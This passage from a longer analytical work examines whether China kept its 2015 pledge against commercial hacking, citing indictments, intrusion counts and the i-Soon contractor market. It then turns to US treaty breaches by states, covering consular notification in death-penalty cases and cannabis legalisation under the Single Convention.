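By 2015 the United States had accused Chinese army officers of hacking into companies' computers to steal designs, prices and legal advice for Chinese firms. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would take part in such theft. Private contractors have since carried out many of the intrusions that American officials blame on China. The Chinese state is often their customer, though sometimes it becomes one only after the theft.

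### What the two presidents promised

The pledge appears in a White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, issued on 25 September 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft by hacking of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The 2015 pledge was a political commitment. Obama called it a "common understanding", and the fact sheet sets no penalty and names nobody to judge disputes. Under the procedure it sets out, each government should promptly answer the other's requests for help and, as far as its own laws allow, investigate attacks from its territory. Senior officials would review the answers twice a year, and there would be a hotline for urgent disagreements.

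A hack breaks the pledge only if a government conducted or knowingly supported it and the aim was to help companies compete. A spy agency does not break the pledge by stealing fighter aircraft plans for its country's air force or by reading a foreign minister's email.

"Knowingly support" plainly covers paying or equipping private hackers, but it is less clear whether it covers leaving them alone. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but said he hoped Xi would show that China was not sponsoring the theft and would enforce the law against private hackers once it learned of them. By that standard, a government falls short if it knows of a thief and does nothing. The written text supports Obama's reading only through the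 duty to answer requests for help. When a reporter asked whether China would prosecute people who had hacked American businesses, Xi said that China opposed such theft and would take American information seriously, but he did not promise any prosecutions.

Like "willfully" in the ring-magnet affair, the word "knowingly" lets a government avoid blame by saying that it did not know.

### The army officers charged in 2014

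Sixteen months before the pledge, an American grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims, including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and a steelworkers' union. The alleged thefts closely matched the commercial interests of Chinese companies. In 2010, while Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating terms with a state-owned firm, one officer stole its specifications for pipes and pipe supports. In 2012 the US Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers were selling solar products in America below fair value. At about the same time, another officer took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its production costs and its lawyers' advice on the trade dispute.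 National defence does not explain that theft, because an army has little use for a solar company's legal advice.

The indictment also alleges that the unit assigned one officer, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming for a state-owned firm between 2006 and at least 2009, including a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. This is direct evidence of instructions, but only from the unit's commanders, who may have been hiring out their staff for their own profit. Xi began a campaign in 2012 against military and government bodies that used state resources for their own ends, so the leadership evidently thought such misuse was a problem. China would be legally responsible for the officers' work even if the commanders arranged it for their own profit. But the work predated the 2015 pledge, and no court has tried the five men.

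### The fall in intrusions

*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, covers 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were working in China or for Chinese interests. Of the 262 intrusions, 182 hit networks in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) shows that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 active groups in 2013, but saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge. In Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

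The pledge cannot have started this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The indictment of the army officers in May 2014 fits the date much better. The threat of sanctions also came too late to start the decline, because Obama did not authorise sanctions on foreign hackers until April 2015. The threat may have deepened it, though. In the weeks before Xi's visit, reports appeared that Washington was preparing to use the new powers against Chinese companies, and FireEye saw a further drop in that period. Kevin Mandia, a senior FireEye executive, counted the threat among several causes that "all contributed to a positive result", according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

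The Chinese army was also changing. Xi moved its hackers into a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, when the fall in commercial hacking was well under way, but the campaign against misuse of state resources had begun three years earlier. If officers did some of the earlier theft as private business, stricter commanders would have reduced it whatever Washington did.

FireEye did not say how much each cause contributed. It found no sign that the groups had changed their behaviour together. One group kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another seems to have shifted from American organisations to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. A single order from Beijing to stop would probably have produced a more uniform change. FireEye doubted that the state had ever directed all 72 groups to the same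 degree, since they included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

Some of the fall may reflect better concealment. FireEye could count only what it detected, and one group switched to tools that were harder to spot after a report exposed its main one. Victims can also take months or years to discover a break-in, so the latest figures in such counts are likely to be too low. The national-security blog emptywheel objected at the time that the numbers might rise as more companies called FireEye in. Late discoveries could explain a dip in the final months but are less likely to explain a two-year decline.

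Whether an intrusion broke the pledge depended on what the hackers intended to do with the data, so even a perfect count of intrusions would not have measured compliance. After September 2015, FireEye saw Chinese groups enter the networks of semiconductor, aerospace and healthcare companies, often without seeing them take anything. One group was collecting files on navigation software, which could serve a missile programme or a commercial competitor. FireEye acknowledged that it could not firmly classify such a theft without seeing how the data was used. In June 2016 a senior American official said that the government was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant.

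### Renewed accusations in 2018

In March 2018 an American trade investigation concluded that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions" into the networks of American companies, according to a presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018). The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) reported in November that cyber theft was becoming more frequent, and harder to trace because hackers were using generic tools that left few distinctive marks. The security firm CrowdStrike saw Chinese state hacking increase, and FireEye said that groups that had gone quiet were active again.

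The trade office had an interest in finding that China had not reformed, because the opposite finding would have undercut the tariffs it had already imposed on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. Some of its evidence was also weak. In one survey it cited, 68 percent of security professionals named China as the leading source of the attacks they saw, but those would include attacks for ordinary espionage. Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency was more careful. He said that people based in China had stepped up their hacking and theft over the past year, and that the government was responsible for some of it.

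An indictment announced that October contains the clearest allegation of direct orders. Two Chinese intelligence officers allegedly directed a team of hackers, and two agents inside a French aerospace company, to steal technology from 13 companies. One target was a jet engine that the French company was developing with an American partner while a Chinese state-owned firm was trying to build its own. According to the indictment, one officer arranged to hand malware to one of the agents at a restaurant, and the agent later confirmed that he had planted it. Because the operation began years before the 2015 pledge, the case is better evidence of how intelligence officers gave instructions than of a broken promise.

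The main case under the pledge came in December. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* accuses Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong of belonging to a group that security researchers call APT10. Both worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin, and allegedly acted "in association with" the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

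From about 2014, APT10 attacked managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. The hackers installed malware disguised as ordinary system files on a provider's machines. They then stole administrators' passwords and used them to enter the networks of the provider's clients. They compressed and encrypted the files they wanted and moved them through another client's computers before sending them out. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a bank, a biotechnology company, a mining company and a car-parts supplier.

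According to the indictment, APT10 hacked service providers from about 2014 into 2018, so it was active in the months when FireEye's count was lowest. Entering through a trusted supplier also helps hackers avoid notice. Part of the apparent fall may therefore be due to a change of method.

Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged hacking violated the 2015 commitment. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, he inferred the commercial purpose from the victims, many of which worked in industries Beijing had chosen to develop in its "Made in China 2025" plan. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the hacking also broke the promises China had made to Britain in 2015 and to the G20 group of large economies, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

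The overlap with the plan suggests a commercial purpose but does not prove one, because the plan covers ten broad industries and anyone who broke into many technology companies would hit many of them. The department's account of the charges does not identify a Chinese company that received any of the files, whereas the 2014 indictment had tied specific thefts to specific negotiations with state-owned firms. APT10 also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which is ordinary espionage. Still, it is hard to think of a security reason for stealing from a mining company and a packaging company, and the breadth of the campaign makes a commercial purpose likely for at least part of it.

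The United States still accuses China of commercial hacking. In May 2024 the Office of the United States Trade Representative found that China had become more aggressive in acquiring foreign technology, particularly through hacking.

### How the contractor market works

In 2024 someone leaked the internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, online. Wu Haibo, a former member of an early group of patriotic hackers called the Green Army, founded the company in Shanghai in 2010. The files showed that it mainly attacked foreign governments, such as those of India, Taiwan and Mongolia. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged Wu, seven colleagues and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police.

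The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) says that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the police and the Ministry of State Security in 31 provinces and municipalities. It sold them stolen data, as well as tools to do their own hacking.

Officials ordered some of the work. In other cases, i-Soon's hackers chose the target themselves, broke in, and then tried to sell the government what they had found. Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, report that the company charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. A provincial police bureau could perhaps spend that much without asking Beijing.

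Freelance hackers and brokers work alongside the companies. Prosecutors also charged Yin Kecheng, a hacker, and Zhou Shuai, a data broker who had worked in i-Soon's consulting division. In 2013 Yin told an associate that he wanted to "break into a big target" and hoped to earn enough from the data to buy a car. At least once, Yin passed stolen data to Zhou, who sold it with the help of an i-Soon employee.

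Brokers sometimes know in advance what their customers want. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* says that in 2020 Zhou seemed to be working from a list that included telecommunications and border-crossing records, and data on public servants and people in the media. The department believes the list almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence. In early 2021 Zhou brokered the sale of documents stolen from an American defence contractor.

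This arrangement is cheap for the agencies and easy to deny. They pay only for results, so the hacker bears the cost of failed attempts. They can also drop a supplier that embarrasses them. The analyst Mei Danowski wrote that Chinese agencies regard a company like i-Soon as "disposable". After the leak, i-Soon moved offices and cut staff, although company records showed it was still operating in 2025.

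Hackers may receive protection as well as money. *Remarks by Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey A. Rosen* announced charges in 2020 against five Chinese members of a group called APT41, who allegedly broke into more than 100 organisations. Several of them also defrauded video-game companies for their own profit. One allegedly boasted that he was "very close" to the Ministry of State Security, which would protect him "unless something very big happens". He and an associate agreed not to hack targets in China. Rosen argued that China could enforce its hacking laws at least as well as the United States, but chose not to when the hackers were useful to it. The man may have exaggerated his connections, but the agreement to avoid Chinese victims suggests that he and his associate expected the police to act against some kinds of hacking and ignore others.

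### Hacks that the state buys afterwards

If a freelancer breaks into an engineering company without telling anyone and a state security bureau buys the files from him a month later, that first purchase is best classed as toleration. The break-in was not an ordered breach, because the central government did not direct it. The quiet purchase also doesn't make the theft the state's own act in law, because it is neither an instruction to steal nor the kind of open approval that made the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran Iran's own act. But the state can't claim that it merely failed to enforce the rules, because its own officials met the thief and rewarded him.

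Repeated purchases start to turn weak enforcement into deliberate cheating. A hacker who has sold ten inboxes to the same bureau knows what the bureau will pay for an eleventh and can expect it to buy. If the bureau also circulates a list of the data it wants, as Zhou's customers seem to have done, it has in effect ordered a type of theft and left the hacker to choose the victim. That is close to a breach ordered by the central government if the ministry in Beijing set the policy, but not if a local bureau acted alone.

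Under the pledge, a bureau that buys files it knows to be stolen is knowingly supporting the theft, whoever had the idea, at least if hackers steal expecting to be paid. Commercial purpose is harder to prove. A police bureau that buys a dissident's emails has not broken the pledge, but one that buys turbine designs and gives them to a manufacturer probably has. If the bureau declines the designs and the freelancer sells them directly to the manufacturer, China's only obligation is to help when the United States asks, although the American victim has lost just as much. A market like i-Soon's makes such direct sales more likely, because the hackers it trains and supports will sometimes have stolen files that no agency wants.

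### Beijing's denials

The Chinese government has consistently denied the accusations. In 2013, after a security firm linked years of corporate theft to Unit 61398, the foreign ministry called such claims "both irresponsible and unprofessional". The government answered the 2018 trade investigation with a 71-page paper in which it dismissed the findings and accused Washington of "trade bullyism". In March 2025 an embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, suggested that the new charges were a "smear" and asked for conclusions based on "sufficient evidence rather than groundless speculation".

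The demand for evidence is partly fair. An indictment gives only the prosecution's account, and a trial is unlikely while the accused stay in China. But in one related case, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom the United States charged in 2014 over stolen data on American military aircraft, pleaded guilty in 2016. The leaked i-Soon files also help because they did not come from American prosecutors, though they contain more about political spying than about commercial theft.

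China's main counter-accusation rests on documents that Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, leaked in 2013. They revealed extensive American spying through computer networks. The state-run newspaper Global Times said this showed American "hypocrisy and arrogance". Obama replied that the United States does not spy to help its companies. The leaks therefore do not rebut the charge that China stole trade secrets for its firms, but they help explain why Beijing might regard the distinction between commercial and other spying as self-serving. The United States has many advanced companies, so it has less to gain from stealing commercial technology.

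### Which companies the pledge would cover

American agencies now often name the Chinese companies they believe are behind an intrusion, but many of these announcements concern spying that the 2015 pledge did not forbid. In January 2025, for example, the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe for an alleged direct role in the intrusions known as Salt Typhoon, according to Willkie's *OFAC sanctions PRC-based actors for compromising networks of government and private entities* (2025). Those intrusions gave Beijing access to American officials' calls and texts. They did serious harm, but reading officials' messages is a traditional purpose of espionage.

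| Company | American allegation | Does the pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Huaying Haitai (charges against two employees, 2018) | They stole from technology companies and the clients of service providers | Yes, if the aim was to help Chinese firms |
| Shanghai Heiying (sanctions, March 2025) | Its owner, Zhou Shuai, sold data from American companies and other organisations | Only if the data was meant to help companies compete |
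| i-Soon (charges against staff, March 2025) | It hacked dissidents, news organisations and governments | Mostly not |
| Sichuan Juxinhe (sanctions, January 2025) | It took part in hacking telecommunications companies | No |
| Integrity Technology Group (sanctions, January 2025) | It had a role in the Flax Typhoon intrusions | Unclear without evidence of purpose |
| Sichuan Silence (sanctions, December 2024) | It had a role in compromising firewalls | Unclear without evidence of purpose |

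Only the first of these cases includes a public American claim that China broke its 2015 promise. A long list of sanctioned companies is good evidence that the Chinese state uses private hackers, but it is little help in estimating how often those hackers steal for Chinese industry.

### The five questions for commercial hacking

Army commanders assigned work to Huang, intelligence officers allegedly ran the jet-engine operation, and police officers gave i-Soon some of its targets. All of these instructions came from organs of the state, but there is no public evidence that China's top leaders ordered anyone to steal trade secrets after September 2015. In the APT10 case, the phrase "in association with" leaves open whether the Tianjin bureau gave orders, bought the results or did both.

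Beijing can hardly claim ignorance of the hacking in general, because two of its ministries were customers. But the leadership may not have known about particular commercial thefts, since i-Soon alone dealt with 43 bureaus.

State-owned companies probably benefited from the thefts alleged in 2014. In the later cases, the hackers earned money and the agencies gained intelligence. The weakest part of the American case is the claim that Chinese industry also benefited, which is mostly inferred from the choice of victims.

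The hackers hid from their victims and foreign investigators. Unlike CFC-11 producers, who hid from Chinese inspectors, i-Soon advertised its services to the Chinese police, and the APT41 hackers stayed out of trouble by sparing targets in China. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a failure of enforcement.

Exposure seems to have reduced hacking for a time. Intrusions fell after the 2014 indictment and fell further as sanctions loomed, but by 2018 American officials and security firms were reporting that they had risen again. The later indictments had no comparable effect, and Rosen complained in 2020 that China had not brought such hackers to justice. Commercial hacking since the pledge is therefore best described as partly tolerated and partly ordered by state agencies. China probably broke its promise in the APT10 case, though proving it would require evidence of who received the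 files.

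## American states, consular rights and cannabis

The United States has also broken treaties through the actions of people its federal government did not direct. Under the constitution, the federal government makes treaties, but the fifty states run most of the police forces and criminal courts. State police often ignored a treaty that entitles arrested foreigners to contact their consulates, and many states now license a cannabis trade that another treaty forbids. Neither breach was secret, so outsiders can see unusually clearly how far the federal government tried to stop them.

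### Three cases in The Hague

The United States ratified the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations in 1969. Article 36 requires police who detain a foreigner to tell that person without delay about the right to contact the consulate. If the detainee asks, the police must also notify the consulate. Consular staff can find a good lawyer and gather evidence from the detainee's home country. This help matters most when prosecutors seek the death penalty. The United States also ratified an Optional Protocol that let parties take disputes over the convention to the International Court of Justice, and relied on it when suing Iran over the Tehran hostages.

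Local police often failed to give the notice that Article 36 requires. State court rules then made the mistake hard to correct. A defendant who did not object at the proper time usually lost the right to object later, and defendants who had never heard of Article 36 did not know to object.

Ángel Breard, a Paraguayan whom a Virginia court had sentenced to death for murder, lost his claim this way. Paraguay sued in April 1998, and the International Court of Justice told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until the court ruled. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked Virginia's governor to delay the execution. But the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the order was not binding, and that the measures at the federal government's disposal might sometimes include "only persuasion". The Supreme Court declined to intervene, the governor refused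 Albright's request, and Virginia executed Breard on 14 April.

Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a killing during a bank robbery in 1982. It executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued on 2 March, and the next day the International Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop Walter's execution. The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without asking for a delay, and Arizona executed Walter that day.

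In its 2001 judgment the International Court held that such orders are binding and that the United States had broken both this order and Article 36. It criticised officials for not making even a plea to the governor, though it did not require Washington to do the impossible. It also found that American courts had breached the treaty by applying the rule on late objections, which prevented them from giving any weight to the violation. In similar cases in future, the United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing.

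The federal government had by then begun to train police in the rule. It had distributed tens of thousands of handbooks and hundreds of thousands of pocket cards, and the International Court accepted that this programme met Germany's demand for a general assurance that the violations would stop. A government trying to prevent an enforcement failure would run such a programme, but it came too late for foreigners already on death row.

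Mexico brought a much larger case, which concerned 54 death sentences, according to ASIL's *Consular Notification and the Death Penalty*. On 31 March 2004, in *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals*, the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to one that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexicans of their rights without delay. Mexico had wanted the convictions annulled, but the judges ordered only review and reconsideration, which meant that a court had to ask whether the missing notice had harmed the defence.

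### The president's order to state courts

On 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush, a former governor of Texas, announced in a memorandum that the United States would "discharge its international obligations" under *Avena* "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his administration withdrew the United States from the Optional Protocol, which prevented other countries from using it to bring new cases against the United States but did not cancel the *Avena* judgment.

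José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas for his part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He asked the state's highest criminal court for the review that Bush had ordered. The court dismissed his application in November 2006, ruling that neither *Avena* nor the memorandum was binding federal law, according to *International Law in the American Courts*.

Medellín appealed to the US Supreme Court with the Bush administration's support. Ted Cruz, then the Texas solicitor general, argued for the state, which had the backing of about two dozen others. L. Bruce Laingen, the senior American diplomat held hostage in Tehran, was among those who filed briefs for Medellín. Americans abroad depend on foreign police respecting the same convention.

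In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Medellín by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that *Avena* created an obligation for the United States under international law. The dispute was over whether a Texas judge had to apply it as American law.

Roberts's answer depended on whether the treaties involved were self-executing. A self-executing treaty takes effect in American courts as soon as the United States ratifies it, while any other treaty needs an act of Congress first. Roberts looked for signs of self-execution in the three agreements that gave *Avena* its force. He read the Optional Protocol as a "bare grant of jurisdiction", which allowed the International Court to hear a dispute but did not settle what legal effect its judgments would have inside a country. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International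 Court's decisions. He took those words as a promise that a country's political branches would act later. The Charter's only remedy for disobedience is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and Roberts thought that American leaders had meant to keep the option of not complying. The third agreement, the International Court's own statute, makes judgments binding only between states, and Medellín was an individual. Medellín's lawyers had also found no country whose courts treated such judgments as directly binding.

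The president's memorandum could not turn the treaty promise into federal law on its own. Congress makes federal law, and the Senate had declined to give the promise that force when it approved the treaty. The administration pointed out that earlier presidents had settled private claims against foreign governments by executive agreement. Roberts replied that none of those presidents had ordered state courts to reopen final criminal judgments. He added that Bush could still seek compliance by other lawful means, and that Congress could pass a statute.

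Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, relied on the clause of the constitution that makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them. He thought the promise to obey the International Court was specific enough for judges to carry out without further legislation, especially when it only required a kind of hearing they hold every day. Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but urged Texas to comply anyway. He wrote that Texas had caused the problem by failing to give notice, and that a hearing would be a small burden because the missing notice had probably not affected Medellín's trial.

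### Texas and Oklahoma

The two courts' decisions were consistent because the Supreme Court decided who inside the United States had to act, while the International Court dealt with the United States as a whole. In its 1999 order on Walter LaGrand, the International Court had already said that a country is responsible for the actions of its competent authorities, whoever they are, and that Arizona's governor was obliged to respect the country's international commitments. Without this principle, a federal country could sign a treaty and avoid responsibility when a province broke it. The same principle made Italy responsible for Sicily's decree.

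Mexico returned to the International Court in June 2008, and in July the court ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other Mexicans. The secretary of state and the attorney general had already written to the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, asking for help. Also in July, Representatives Howard Berman and Zoe Lofgren introduced a bill to let foreigners in Medellín's position seek review in court, but it never left committee. Texas executed him on 5 August, after the Supreme Court had refused, by five votes to four, to delay the execution to give Congress time to act. In January 2009 the International Court held that the execution had breached its July order and that *Avena* remained binding.

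Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a similar bill in June 2011. The Obama administration asked the Supreme Court to delay the execution of Humberto Leal, another of the 51, so that Congress could consider it. The justices again refused by five votes to four, Texas executed Leal in July, and Leahy's bill also failed. Texas has since executed others named in *Avena*.

Oklahoma showed that a state could comply without a federal order. It had scheduled the execution of Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51, for 18 May 2004. On 13 May, the state's highest criminal court halted the execution and ordered a hearing on whether the lack of consular notice had harmed him. Governor Brad Henry commuted the sentence to life without parole the same day, citing the International Court's ruling and the protection that the treaty gives Americans abroad. Both decisions came nine months before Bush's memorandum. Oklahoma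 nevertheless supported Texas in the Supreme Court in 2007, which suggests that a state may be willing to carry out a treaty but unwilling to concede that a president can order it to.

### Legal cannabis and the Single Convention

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs has bound the United States since 1967. Article 4(c) requires governments to limit the production, trade, use and possession of the drugs the treaty covers, including cannabis, exclusively to medical and scientific purposes. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) lists the treaty's detailed rules for medical supply, which include licences for manufacturers, limits on how much each may make, prescriptions for patients, and a government monopoly on buying the crop from growers.

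Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970 largely to carry out the convention. The act put cannabis in Schedule I, the most strictly controlled of its five schedules of drugs. States have their own drug laws, and their police make nearly all cannabis arrests.

California allowed medical cannabis in 1996, and forty states now have medical systems. In November 2012, voters in Colorado and Washington state legalised cannabis for all adults. By December 2025, according to the United Nations drug office's page *Cannabis legalization and regulations*, 28 American jurisdictions had legal provisions for non-medical cannabis, and most of them allowed companies to grow and sell it for profit.

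These laws end punishment for users, and state agencies also issue licences to grow and sell cannabis for a purpose the treaty forbids. Like the provincial bureau's licence for the imagined gas plant, these licences count as acts of the country.

### What Washington could have done

Congress cannot order a state to make cannabis a crime. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not command states to pass laws. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress may not conscript local officers either, and struck down a requirement that they run background checks on handgun buyers. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the same principle to strike down a federal law that stopped states from repealing their own bans on sports betting. Colorado was therefore free to drop its cannabis penalties, and the federal government could not make Colorado's police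 enforce the federal ban.

This rule protects state governments, not the businesses they license. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could ban cannabis even when people grew it at home for medical use under state law. Federal agents could arrest licensed sellers or seize their buildings, and federal lawyers could ask courts to strike down the licensing systems. Congress could also make some federal grants depend on a state's drug laws.

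These powers worked when federal prosecutors used them. In 2011 the four chief federal prosecutors in California threatened to seize property from landlords who rented to cannabis shops, and hundreds of shops closed. Sending letters to landlords takes few staff, and prosecutors can find the addresses in a state's register of licensed shops.

The Justice Department chose instead to limit enforcement. On 29 August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole told federal prosecutors to concentrate on eight concerns, including sales to children, profits for criminal gangs and shipments into states that still banned cannabis. They should usually leave other cases to state authorities where the state strictly regulated its market. Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who opposed legalisation, withdrew this guidance in January 2018, but no wave of prosecutions against licensed businesses followed.

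Congress has also restricted enforcement. Since December 2014, its spending laws have barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the ban prevents the department from prosecuting people who fully comply with those laws. The ban does not cover recreational sales, but the Congressional Research Service's *Funding Limits on Federal Prosecutions of State-Legal Medical Marijuana* (2024) reports that recreational businesses, like medical ones, operate openly in parts of the country.

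The federal government had a reasonable case for restraint. If federal agents had closed every licensed shop, Colorado would not have had to restore its own penalties, and its police could have ignored the street dealers who replaced the shops. The result might have been more uncontrolled cannabis, contrary to the treaty's purpose. But this argument is about how best to use federal power, a choice Bush did not have in Medellín's case once the Supreme Court had ruled.

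### The Board's objections and the flexible reading

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties for the United Nations, has repeatedly accused the United States of violating international law since 2013, according to MJBizDaily's *INCB Report*. The board has also criticised medical cannabis programmes that fail to control production or to put patients under proper medical supervision.

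William Brownfield, the State Department's senior official on drugs, set out the American position in October 2014. He said that governments should defend the conventions but interpret them flexibly, because the world had changed since 1961, and should tolerate each other's policies. He asked how he could object to another country's experiment when two American states were selling cannabis.

The legal argument for flexibility rests mainly on Article 36 of the Single Convention, which is unrelated to the consular rule of the same number. It requires governments to punish drug offences, but "subject to their constitutional limitations", and another paragraph leaves prosecution to domestic law. An American lawyer can argue that the constitution prevents the federal government from making states punish cannabis offences, that the federal ban remains in force, and that no treaty obliges prosecutors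 to pursue every case.

In its report for 2022, the INCB agreed that the treaties allow discretion over prosecution, and that a country need not convict or imprison people for minor possession. But Article 4(c), which limits drugs to medical and scientific purposes, contains no exception for constitutional limits, so a government that cannot punish a sale still may not permit and regulate it.

The Board has the better argument. Prosecutorial discretion might excuse Cole's memorandum, but it does not excuse Colorado's licensing of recreational cannabis sales. The federal structure does not excuse it either. Cannabis Now quotes the Board's discussion of whether a federal government is accountable when it "does not have the power to compel" a state or province. That description only partly fits a breach by American states, because Washington cannot compel their legislatures but can act against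 the businesses they license.

The Board's complaints have had no visible effect. WOLA, a Washington research and advocacy group that favours drug reform, calls them a "standard cut-and-paste reaction". IDPC and GDPO (2023), two drug-policy research groups, point to the treaty's stronger measures in Article 14, which apply when a country seriously endangers the convention's aims. As a last resort, the Board can recommend that other countries stop trading controlled drugs with the offender. Such an embargo could deprive patients of medicines, and few governments would want to impose one on the United States over cannabis.

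The INCB (2026) reports that governments in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs increasingly disagree on subjects including how the conventions apply to non-medical cannabis. In 2024, the commission voted on resolutions for the first time instead of adopting them by consensus. Canada and Uruguay, which have legalised cannabis nationally, also contributed to this disagreement, but the United States had for decades been the main defender of the rule that its states now break.

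### Rescheduling in 2026

The federal health department recommended in August 2023 that cannabis move to Schedule III, which has lighter controls. The Justice Department concluded in a 2024 legal opinion that the Single Convention allowed the move if the DEA added restrictions to cover the gaps. Hearings planned for January 2025 never took place. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to finish the process as quickly as the law allowed.

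On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche was immediately moving cannabis medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration and medical cannabis sold under state licences to Schedule III. All other cannabis, including cannabis sold for recreation, stayed in Schedule I pending a new hearing on whether to move it too.

Blanche used the treaty as his authority for the change. The Controlled Substances Act lets the attorney general put a drug in whichever schedule he thinks best carries out America's treaty obligations, without the usual scientific findings and procedures. The DEA argued that confining the change to medical products respects the treaty's limit on non-medical use. It also set up federal registration for state-licensed medical businesses and kept the requirement for import and export permits. These steps bring the regulation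 of medical cannabis closer to what the treaty requires.

The treaty's requirement of a government monopoly on the wholesale trade is harder to satisfy. DEA exempted state-licensed medical cannabis from it under an exception for "medicinal cannabis". But DEA's own regulations define that term as a product that companies can legally market under federal food and drug law, and state-licensed cannabis generally lacks the necessary approval. Elsewhere in the rule that created the exemption, DEA writes that state-licensed cannabis must satisfy the requirements for purchase and sale by the agency, which is difficult to reconcile with the exemption.

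Challengers asked a federal appeals court in May to review the April order. The hearing on wider rescheduling took place over the summer, and DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) links to transcripts for eleven days of it. Only opponents of rescheduling could take part, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for legalisation. In October the judge, Derek Julius, refused to reopen the hearing over a critical report from Congress's watchdog agency, but allowed written arguments about the report. Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026), and the judge had not yet made a recommendation.

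The new rules are already affecting medical cannabis businesses. Two days after a federal deadline of 29 November, Jackson (2026) complained in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that rules suited to pharmaceutical drugs were "tearing through state medical cannabis markets". Some of that disruption comes from applying treaty-style controls to an industry that developed without them.

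Even full rescheduling would not end the breach. The Congressional Research Service's *State Marijuana "Legalization" and Federal Drug Law* (2024) explains that a move to Schedule III would not make state-legal markets lawful under federal law. In its response to Trump's order, quoted in Cannabis & Tech Today's *The International Narcotics Control Board Responds to Trump's Executive Order*, the Board said that rescheduling would not appear to break the treaties but that permitting non-medical use does. Blanche has shown little interest in closing the recreational shops. In October he said he was not trying to "micromanage" state cannabis laws, according to Angell's *DEA judge rejects cannabis rescheduling opponents' request for delay* (2026).

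### Lack of power and lack of will

President Bush tried to make Texas comply, but the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so. For the president, the breach was an involuntary defection, much like Putnam's example from the Kennedy Round.

The federal government as a whole has a weaker excuse. Congress is part of the central government, it knew about *Avena*, and Roberts had told it that a statute would solve the problem. The bills were modest, since they would have given prisoners a hearing and not their freedom. Congress left the breach in place, which fits the definition of toleration. Bush's effort was also limited. He relied on a memorandum for three years, and the first bill came only weeks before Texas executed Medellín.

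Congress and the executive branch both had powers to act against the cannabis trade and chose not to use them. The Justice Department told its prosecutors not to intervene, Congress cut off funding for some cases, and three presidents, from both parties, left recreational sales largely alone. This is a tolerated breach, although the federal government could have reduced the trade but probably not ended it, because it cannot command the states.

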